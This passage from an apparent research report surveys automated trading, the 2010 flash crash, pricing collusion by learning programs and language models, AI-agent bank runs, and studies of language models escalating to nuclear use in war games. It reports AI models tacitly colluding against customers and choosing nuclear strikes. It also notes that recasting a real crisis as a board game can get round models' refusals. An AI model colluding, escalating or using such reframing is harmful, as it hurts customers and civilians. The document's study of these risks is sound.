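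It gave the job to a program whose only rule was to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In the year before the crash, the firm had made a sale at least as large, but its staff had entered some orders by hand and its programs had taken price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

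Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try never to hold much. By 2:41 they had built up about 3,300 contracts, and their programs started selling too. The E-Mini fell about 3 per cent in the next three minutes. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fall spread to the share market when arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares to offset them.

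Then the high-frequency programs began passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This was disastrous because the 9 per cent rule tied sales to trading volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the rule requires a sale of 900 in the next. If fast traders then swap contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 20,000, it requires 1,800, even though no new buyers have arrived. By 2:45 the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

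At 2:45:28 an automatic circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds because the next trades would have pushed the price outside a set range. When trading resumed, there were fewer sellers and more buyers, and the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund manager's program kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51 but did no further damage.

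The pause helped, but it covered only one contract. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving so strangely, which left almost no buyers for some companies' shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes before, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades afterwards.

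Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", since the market was already short of buyers when the large sale began. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that day that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. Economists still disagree about how much each factor mattered.

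These were simple algorithms that followed fixed rules, with no AI and no shared model. The crash is evidence that delegation and tight coupling can cause a crash by themselves, even when each rule looks reasonable to the firm that wrote it.

### How programs learn to keep prices high

Prices can also stay too high, even without a panic. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns £600 a day if they compete hard, and £1,000 if both charge what a single owner would charge. A station that undercuts the other earns £1,600 for one day. If its rival then cuts its own price and both raise their prices slowly, each earning £600, £700, £800 and £900 on the next four days, the first station loses £1,000 compared with leaving its price alone, which is more than the £600 it gained by undercutting. Two owners who both understand this can keep prices high without speaking to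 each other.

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could discover this by themselves. They used Q-learning, an old and simple form of AI that learns by trial and error. Each program kept a table with an estimated value for every price it could charge, given the prices that both firms had charged in the round before. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 pairs of previous prices and 3,375 entries. After each round the program corrected one entry:

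new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × the highest Q in the next round]

Here s is the pair of previous prices, p is the price the program has just charged, α sets how much each new result counts, and δ is the weight on future profits, which was 0.95 in the main experiment. The programs mostly chose the price with the highest value but sometimes picked one at random, less often over time. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

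In the simulated market each unit cost 1 to supply. Competition would have produced a price of about 1.47 and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. The programs usually settled well above the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A station in the example that earned £940 a day would have a profit gain of 340/400, or 0.85, which was roughly the average in the main experiment with two firms. The average fell to about 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

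A high price alone doesn't prove collusion, because two programs that had failed to learn how to compete would also charge too much. To tell the two apart, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the old high price over the next several rounds. The cut was usually unprofitable for the program that made it. This pattern of punishment followed by a return to high prices is the main reason to call the result tacit collusion. When the researchers gave future profits less weight, which makes punishment less of a deterrent, the programs earned less extra profit.

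Critics doubted that it could happen in practice. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years, so a firm would have to train its program in a simulation and hope that its real rivals behaved like the simulated ones. Once the program had finished learning, a clever competitor could also exploit it.

### Language models as price-setters

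Language models avoid the problem of slow training because their developers have already trained them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had them set prices in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each model received all past prices and its own sales, along with instructions in everyday language to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation, price wars or the fact that the competitor was a computer. In sessions of 300 rounds, pairs of models quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

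The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and the other noted that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopolist. Few managers would suspect that telling a model to focus on long-term profit could cost their customers money, and a regulator would find nothing illegal in the instruction.

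To find out why the models kept prices up, the researchers looked at the reasoning that the models wrote before each decision. Models with the first instructions wrote more about avoiding price wars. Because written reasoning can be a poor guide to what determines a model's choice, the researchers also tested its effect directly. They reset a session to an earlier point, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session, and let the model continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. Reasoning about price wars was therefore one cause of the high prices, though it is unclear what in the models' training produced that reasoning.

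Fish and colleagues first released this work in January 2024, when models were much weaker. In the August 2026 version, they report that the results also hold for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The results also hold when demand is noisy, when one firm has an advantage, and when the firms use different algorithms. So better models do not necessarily make pricing more competitive, and getting algorithms from different suppliers may not restore competition.

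More capable AI systems might be more likely to keep prices high. Fish and colleagues cite research in which human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills overestimated what they could gain by undercutting. If profit-seeking firms consider this good pricing, it will be hard to train a model to price well for its owner without also training it to collude.

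Competition can weaken in other ways. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products. The firms had memory but could not communicate with each other, and they divided the products between them, so each faced less competition for its own. The paper also describes a 2026 study by Affonso, which found that a shopping platform and its sellers could each learn, without any agreement, strategies that exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents and left the customers worse off.

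Some firms have begun to use generative AI in pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Nobody has shown that these companies' tools collude.

### AI traders that hold back

Financial traders can collude by trading less. Suppose two funds learn that a share is worth £10 more than its current price, and that the price rises by £1 for every 1,000 shares they buy between them. If they compete, each buys about 3,333 shares. The price rises by £6.67, leaving a gain of £3.33 a share, or about £11,100 for each fund. If each buys only 2,500, the price rises by £5 and each fund makes £12,500. The funds gain at the expense of whoever sold to them, and the price becomes less informative because it has moved only halfway to the share's value.

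Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024) that Q-learning programs can learn to hold back in this way. In their simulated market, a few such programs traded as informed speculators alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to a share's value, and a market maker, who sets the price. The programs earned more than competition would have allowed, without communicating with each other.

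This happened in two ways, under different conditions. When there was little noise and prices did not already reflect most of the available information, the programs learned to deter each other by retaliating, much as the pricing programs had. If the price moved too far, which suggested that someone had traded too aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while. This doesn't work when there is a lot of noise, because a large price move no longer reveals who caused it.

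But in noisy markets the programs still earned too much, for a less impressive reason that Dou, Goldstein and Ji call "artificial stupidity". If a program tries an aggressive trade and has bad luck, it rates the trade as poor and stops trying it, so it never corrects the mistake. If it has good luck, it rates the trade too highly, but it keeps trying the trade and corrects the rating. Over time this drives it towards cautious trades. A single program with this bias would merely lose business to its rivals. The bias leads to high profits only in a monoculture, where all the programs share it because they learn in the same way, and so all hold back.

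A competition authority might look for threats and punishments among the programs in a noisy market and find none, because the programs are only making the same error. The error would still affect other investors in much the same way as collusion enforced by threats.

### Petrol stations and power markets

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities as it happens. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and colleagues, 2024) examines how the software affected stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

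They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often or responding faster to rivals' price changes, for example. A simple comparison could still have misled them, because a station might buy the software while also improving its shop. They therefore used the decisions of each brand's headquarters, which affect whether a station adopts the software but depend less on local conditions.

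Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better predictions of demand should have raised margins at stations without rivals too. In places with exactly two stations, margins increased only if both appeared to have adopted the software. In a 2020 version of the study, the increase in those places was about 28 per cent and began roughly a year after adoption, long enough for software to have learned from experience. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that increase would add about 2 cents to the price.

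The German study shows much less about how the software raised prices. The researchers could not inspect it, and their method will have misclassified some stations. Software that follows fixed rules can also raise prices. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in a theoretical model that a seller with faster software can discourage rivals from cutting prices because it is certain to match their cuts, with no learning or punishment involved. The German result is good evidence that automated pricing can cost customers money in a real market, but only moderate evidence that the programs learned to collude.

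Wholesale electricity seems even better suited to tacit collusion. A few large generators compete in the same auction every day, often many times a day, and can study one another's past offers. Companies have apparently colluded this way without AI. In 2013 the power market watchdog in Alberta, Canada, argued that companies were recognising each other's offers in an anonymous public list, because some priced theirs in distinctive patterns, and that this helped them keep prices up.

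The evidence on AI collusion in electricity markets comes from simulations. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) had simple learning programs operate simulated batteries, buying power at low prices and selling it at high ones. The programs soon held back from competing with each other. Abada and Lambin traced at least part of this to the programs' failure to explore enough alternatives, which resembles the artificial stupidity of the trading programs. Software already submits offers for real batteries, such as the one at Hornsdale in South Australia, but no published study seems to have found AI bidders colluding in a real power market.

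### Why AI traders might herd less, or more

While collusion makes prices too stable, herding would make them unstable. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve has repeatedly warned about herding. In February 2025, he said that widespread use of generative AI could lead to herding and amplify market swings, according to Reg Report's *Fed top supervisor urges approach of ‘agility, flexibility’ by regulators* (2025). In November 2026, EconoTimes reports, he explained that if traders rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, they may respond to news in similar ways, and a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt whole markets.

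The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the body that monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, shares this concern. Its report *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Stephen Cecchetti, Robin Lumsdaine, Tuomas Peltonen and colleagues, 2025) lists the uniformity of models, along with AI's speed and people's excessive trust in it, among the features of AI that could make a crisis worse.

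An experiment by two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, seems to contradict this. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) gave language models a trading game that other researchers had given to finance professionals. A share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time, and the traders then buy, sell or do nothing, one after another. The price moves after each trade to reflect what the trade reveals.

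The share's price starts at 50. If the first trader buys, that suggests they had a good hint, and the price rises to 70. If the second trader's hint is bad, the two hints cancel out, so the share is worth 50 on average and the second trader should sell at 70. A trader who buys anyway, because the first one did, is herding. The professionals made the rational choice only about half the time. The language models did so more often and relied mostly on their own hints, so Hansen and Lee suggested that AI advice might lead to fewer price bubbles.

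The researchers reported limits to their results. In some versions of the game, following others is sensible. If the price adjusts too slowly, three purchases might raise it only to 65, even though a trader with a bad hint should by then value the share at about 84. The models could be led to herd in such cases when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit. In other versions, the models also showed some human-like biases.

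Barr and the European committee can still be right, because Hansen and Lee tested imitation, in which a trader ignores its own information and copies others. The traders Barr describes can reach the same conclusion without copying each other, because they act on the same information with the same model. Economists sometimes call this "spurious herding".

Traders who each follow their own information, as the models did in the experiment, can still all be wrong together if that information comes from one model. If 100 traders follow independent hints that are each right 70 per cent of the time, about 70 will trade in the right direction, and the majority will almost never be wrong. If all 100 instead read one news story through one model that is also right 70 per cent of the time, they will all be wrong in 30 per cent of cases. Hansen and Lee's test would show no herding in such a market, but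 the market could still crash.

So the answer depends on how varied the traders' information is and how differently their models interpret it. The experiment better describes funds that buy their own data and adapt their models to different strategies, while Barr's worry applies more to millions of small investors who ask the same chatbot what a central bank's announcement means. Little is known about markets that mix the two. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language models in simulated asset markets, found that very different patterns could emerge and that it was hard to predict whether a price bubble would form.

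### A bank run in minutes

Barr's speech of November 2026 also described how customers' AI agents could cause a bank run. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) recounts his argument. Until now, a customer has had to order each transfer, but an agent could watch interest rates and signs of trouble at every bank and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a run could develop within minutes, faster than banks can raise cash or regulators can intervene.

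Banks are vulnerable to sudden withdrawals because they lend out most of the money that customers deposit. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits and keeps £1.5 billion in cash. If nervous customers withdraw £2 billion over two weeks, the bank can cover the £500 million shortfall by selling bonds or borrowing from the central bank. If their AI agents all request the money within five minutes, the bank runs out of cash before it has time to do either. Once other customers learn that the bank cannot pay, they have good reason to withdraw their money too, even if the first alarm was false.

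People have already come close to this speed. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in a day, mostly online, and asked for another $100 billion the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Many of its customers were technology companies that knew the same investors and heard the same warnings. AI agents could lead customers who have never met to react together in the same way.

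Most people leave their savings where they are even when another bank pays slightly more interest, and banks rely on this when they make long-term loans. AI agents that moved money for an extra tenth of a percentage point would take away this stability in ordinary times, a slower danger than a bank run. Banks would have to pay more for deposits or keep more cash, which would reduce their profits but might also leave them better prepared for a run.

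No run of this kind has been reported. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as reasons one is unlikely soon. Banks also limit and check large transfers, and they have a reason to block such agents because unverified ones are already turning up in customers' accounts. Deposit insurance should also help if agents take it into account. It covers up to $250,000 per depositor at an American bank, so moving a smaller balance makes it no safer. But more than 90% of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the limit, so the more realistic danger is agents that manage cash for companies.

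The type of agent may also matter, since language models were less prone to runs than simple learning programs in the ECB simulation by Anand and colleagues. Barr's mechanism is plausible, but nobody has tested it with real deposits.

### From small simulations to large institutions

Calvano, Fish, Dou, Hansen and their colleagues all ran their experiments in small simulated markets, usually with one product or one share and often with only two competitors. The battery study and *Machine Spirits* were simulations too, as was *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which explicitly warns that its results are not forecasts of real crises. Only the flash crash and the German petrol stations provide evidence from real markets, and it is not known in either case whether the software was the kind of AI that institutions are now buying.

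Some real markets have only a few competitors. Four generators may supply most of a region's electricity, and a handful of banks handle much of the trading in some government bonds. The results of the collusion experiments probably apply best to markets like these, where the same few firms compete repeatedly and can see what the others did. They apply less well to the shares of a big company, which thousands of investors trade for different reasons. Calvano's results support this, since the extra profit shrank as the number of firms grew.

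The simulations also leave out checks on the programs that large institutions run. A bank's trading system has loss limits, staff who monitor it, and lawyers who watch for breaches of competition law. Its rivals hire people to find and exploit predictable behaviour. These checks would break up some collusion and prevent some rash selling. But loss limits can themselves force many banks to sell at the same time, as happened to the funds with borrowed money in Britain in 2022. A large bank also moves prices far more than any one trader in Hansen and Lee's game could.

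Sensitivity to wording is perhaps the biggest obstacle to applying the language-model results to real firms. If one sentence in the instructions can move prices from moderately high to almost monopoly level, an experiment with invented instructions can't predict what a bank's system will do with the bank's own instructions, which may run to many pages and change every month. The bank could find out by testing its system against copies of itself and against other models, but it couldn't test against its competitors' systems, because they keep those secret.

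None of these experiments connects a market to anything outside it. The simulated traders can lose money, but they cannot cut off a power station's credit or cause a blackout, so the results provide little evidence about whether trouble among trading systems would spread to other sectors. The best evidence on that question is still the 2022 collateral crisis among energy companies, in which people made the decisions.

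## Would AI systems escalate a military crisis?

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides respond to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before commanders can judge what is happening. In an article that CNAS (2018) republished in part, he writes that stock exchanges have circuit breakers to halt trading, but nothing similar can halt two armed forces in a crisis.

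No flash war has happened. Researchers have tested slower decisions, in simulations where language models play national leaders or advise them. The models often escalate, sometimes to nuclear weapons, but the rates depend so much on the simulation's rules and wording that researchers can't use them to predict what a model would do in a real crisis.

### From a sensor reading to a counter-move

Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with armed, uncrewed boats. A boat on one side detects a radar signal from a boat on the other. Its software compares the signal with a library of known ones and classifies it as the kind of radar that aims missiles. The software estimates the threat, chooses one of the responses that its commanders allow, and jams the radar. The other boat loses its radar picture. Its software treats jamming as a likely prelude to an attack and calls in three more boats,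 which switch on their own aiming radars. The first boat now detects several aiming radars instead of one and fires.

Normally, this sequence pauses between the classification and the response while a person decides what to do. An officer can consider whether the signal might be something else, wait for another reading, or radio the other side. Rules of engagement, the orders about when forces may shoot, often reserve the more serious steps for a senior commander. But if each round of sensing and responding takes four seconds and the officer needs five minutes, 75 rounds will pass before the officer decides.

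The exchange can grow even if both sides only want to respond in kind. Suppose each system tries to match the force the other has just used, but overestimates it by 10 per cent. After 25 responses, which take 100 seconds in total, the force is nearly eleven times what it was at the start. If both systems underestimated by 10 per cent, the force would shrink towards zero.

Commanders might accept the risk because they fear being slower than the enemy. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for the podcast 80,000 Hours, recalls a question from Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary. He asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre also wondered how anyone would end a war fought at that speed. Leaders on both sides would have to agree to a ceasefire, and then every system would have to receive the order and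 stop fighting.

The comparison with markets is limited because a program can make thousands of trades in a second, whereas a missile takes minutes to arrive and a boat that has fired all its missiles has to go back for more. These delays give people some time to intervene. A flash war is probably most plausible in cyberattacks, jamming and close combat between drones, and much less plausible between whole armies.

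### What human doubt contributed in 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, and its screens showed a large Soviet nuclear strike. Fighter aircraft took off, missile crews went on alert, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alarm within minutes.

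On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He doubted it because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the attack. He reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a war. But they would have had only minutes to decide, at a time of high tension between the two countries.

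The officers in 1979 compared the alarm with other sensors. Engineers can automate that check fairly easily by requiring two kinds of sensor to agree before an alarm goes any further. In 1983 it was too early for the radars to have detected anything, and Petrov relied partly on the argument that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Rodriguez asks whether an AI would have been "flexible and wise enough to make the same judgement". Software with fixed rules would have made it only if a programmer had anticipated the case. A current language model could probably make the argument, but its training data almost certainly includes accounts of Petrov's decision, so testing it on his alarm would reveal little about how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

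### The first war games with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could send messages and take up to three other actions a day, from a list of 27 that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. In each run, one model played all eight countries. The researchers tested each of five models ten times from each of three starting points (no initial conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 runs.

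The researchers scored each action on a scale from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear strike, with non-nuclear violence at 28. All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. In the neutral scenario, which began without any attack, GPT-3.5's average score more than doubled, from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any scenario. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, chose nuclear strikes about 7 per cent of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

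These models are now history, but the large differences between models and the sudden jumps in violence have both reappeared in later studies.

Rivera's experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had 214 national security experts in 48 teams play through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated such teams in 80 games for each set-up. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon do the targeting.

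The models were bad at playing different kinds of people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A real team may include someone who objects, which can matter a great deal in a crisis.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argued that careful users could avoid much of the escalation. They ran Rivera's neutral scenario ten times for each change they tested, using a small open-weight model from the French developer Mistral. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making its choices less random cut the score by 48 per cent. However, the countries still escalated somewhat, and the study did not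 measure whether they achieved their aims. A commander who expected to lose might also delete the instruction to consider de-escalation.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action, and then chose its real action, which could be different. Its 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

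At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes, which could destroy a whole country. The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
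|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three quarters of those games, whereas without a deadline it used them only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other two models. Tests without a deadline would have made it look safe. Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

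No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

The game's rules explain some of this. Territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated further on that turn, and a big enough lead won the game. Using nuclear weapons wore down both sides' forces but could still win the game. Each nuclear-level move also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which always made the move one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this rule caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe move both times, so its 14 per cent in the table comes entirely from accidents. Gemini started the third war deliberately.

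The 95 per cent figure also depends on the length of the games. An average game had about 16 turns, and so about 31 choices by the two sides. If each choice independently had a 10 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 96 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. According to the same post, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 per cent of its moves. Somebody who heard only the 95 per cent figure might think the models chose nuclear weapons at almost every opportunity.

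### Single recommendations

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured separate recommendations instead of whole games. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real countries as the decision-makers. The models answered every version of every scenario five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, they could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

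ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, recommended one of the two nuclear options least often, in 8 per cent of its answers. GLM, from Baidu's competitor Zhipu, did so most often, in 23 per cent, and nearly all of those were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but only in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

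All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An officer who relied on such advice and asked a question only once could not tell that the next answer might be different.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in which a nuclear launch always wins and the victim cannot retaliate. Five models launched in most runs, whatever the language of the prompt. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. With the English prompt, an instruction to write out all of its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while an instruction to analyse in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37 per cent. An army that adopted the model could drastically change the model's advice with an instruction that seems unrelated to war.

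### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5.2 was tested in all three of the 2026 studies. It launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's game, but used nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of Payne's games without a deadline. No model that Jensen and colleagues tested recommended a nuclear threat or strike in more than 23 per cent of answers. The studies measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a fixed tendency in the model does not easily explain such a wide range. The situation and the wording probably account for much of it.

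The experiments also had no real stakes. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) quotes Tong Zhao, a scholar at Princeton, who suggested that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the models' actions would have real consequences, but nobody knows whether this affected them as it would affect a person. Touchent found that several models refused to answer direct questions about launching nuclear weapons and took part only when the launch was a move in a board game. Models might therefore be more cautious in a real crisis than in these experiments. But the finding also suggests that a user could get around this caution by describing a real crisis as an exercise.

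Training texts may make the models more likely to escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that few authors explain how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on appearing willing, and express their doubts in private, where developers cannot collect them. Fiction could have the opposite effect. Touchent suggests that Japanese stories such as *Barefoot Gen*, a comic about the bombing of Hiroshima, may help explain the models' restraint in Japanese. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study could inspect the training data or test the effect of changing it.

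Panda and Reddie also object to using these games in place of ordinary war games, which are used to study how people make decisions, whereas games between models provide evidence about models. The objection matters less here, because the question is how AI would behave, but it is a good reason not to treat Payne's results as a forecast of a real crisis.

In Payne's game, a model's choice took effect immediately. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though he added that models already advise human strategists. A model that only advises can still do harm, because if every option it lists is forceful, a tired staff may never discuss any others. Governments may also have a reason to let models do more than advise. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz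 suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more believable because people have less control over them.

None of these experiments tests a flash war. The models took turns and had time to write out their reasoning, and each turn in Rivera's game represented a day. In a real flash war, most of the systems would probably be fast, specialised programs for sensors and weapons, which might behave quite differently from a language model.

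### Could AI slow a crisis down?

People misjudge things under pressure too. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might, but the ship's computers correctly recorded that it was climbing. An AI that noticed the contradiction and warned the captain might have prevented the disaster.

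Better information could also save time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. If AI shortened the time needed to confirm a launch from eight minutes to two, leaders would have six more minutes to look for a mistake or call the other side. This would calm the crisis only if they used the time that way, and they might strike back sooner instead. Elbaum and Panter, who are generally optimistic about these models, list AI's speed as a possible weakness in a crisis because leaders often need to slow things down.

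There is little evidence for a calming effect, and it comes mostly from simulations in which a model escalated less after a change of wording or settings. In Lamparth's experiment, experts and models played separately, so it could not show whether AI advice makes people more careful. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* proposes an AI that could veto a nuclear launch but never start one, so it could not begin a flash war. However, a government would have to trust it not to block a response to a real attack, and few are likely to.

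### When a civilian failure looks like an attack

The military warning system in the invented story mistakes a blackout, a lost radar and a falling market for the start of an attack. People using simple equipment have made similar mistakes. In November 1961, the headquarters of the American nuclear bomber force lost contact with NORAD and several warning radars at the same time. Officers believed the lines were independent, so an attack seemed more likely than a coincidence, and bomber crews prepared to take off. In fact, the lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, which had failed.

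During a huge blackout in the north-eastern United States in November 1965, some of the sensors meant to distinguish power cuts from nuclear explosions malfunctioned and indicated explosions. A government emergency centre went on full alert. In February 1998, hackers broke into Pentagon computers during a military build-up in the Gulf. American officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. There seems to be no comparable case of a market fall causing a military alert, and the flash crash of 2010 did not cause one.

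The officers in 1961 treated several signs with one cause as separate evidence, and AI systems could make the same mistake. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and that a blackout, a cyber alarm and a market fall are each ten times as likely during an attack as on an ordinary day. A system that treats them as three independent signs multiplies the odds by 1,000 and puts the chance of an attack at about 9 per cent. But if the blackout set off the cyber alarm and the market fall, the three count as one sign, and the chance is about 1 in 1,000.

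No published study seems to have tested whether a military AI would misread civilian failures in this way, so the idea remains conjecture. The closest test is Rivera's cyberattack scenario. Compared with the neutral scenario, it raised the average escalation score of two models and lowered that of the other three, and most of the differences were small. But the scenario told the models which country had carried out the attack, so it didn't test whether they would mistake a civilian failure for one. Researchers could run a better test cheaply by giving a model the same reports of a blackout, a cyber alarm and falling prices many times, telling it in half of the runs that a storm had brought down a power line, and measuring how much its estimate of the likelihood of an attack changed.

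## Who would hold power, and could people take decisions back?

The institution that runs an AI system can switch it off, the company that supplies the model can withdraw it, and the state with authority over that company can overrule both. They may disagree about whether to change or stop the system, and it may also do things that none of them chose.

| Holder of power | What it can change | What it can switch off | What it can refuse |
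|---|---|---|---|
| Institution that runs the system | Instructions, data, permissions and choice of supplier | Its own system, if it can do the work another way | To delegate a decision or follow a recommendation |
| Company that supplies the model | The model's training and later versions | A model on its own servers, but not a copy that the customer holds | To sell the model, or to accept certain uses |
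| State with authority over the supplier | The law, and the terms on which it buys AI | Sales and exports, by order | A licence or a contract |
| AI system | Whatever its permissions, or a security flaw, let it reach | Nothing, unless it has access to the controls | Tasks that its training leads it to decline |

A supplier's power over a customer depends mostly on where the model runs. The supplier can immediately cut off a bank that uses its data centre, but a bank with its own copy would lose only later versions. A state can often exert power over both supplier and customer, as the United States did with the export order that led to the cut-off of June 2026. Governments also buy AI, and they can use their regulatory powers to pressure suppliers into giving them what they want.

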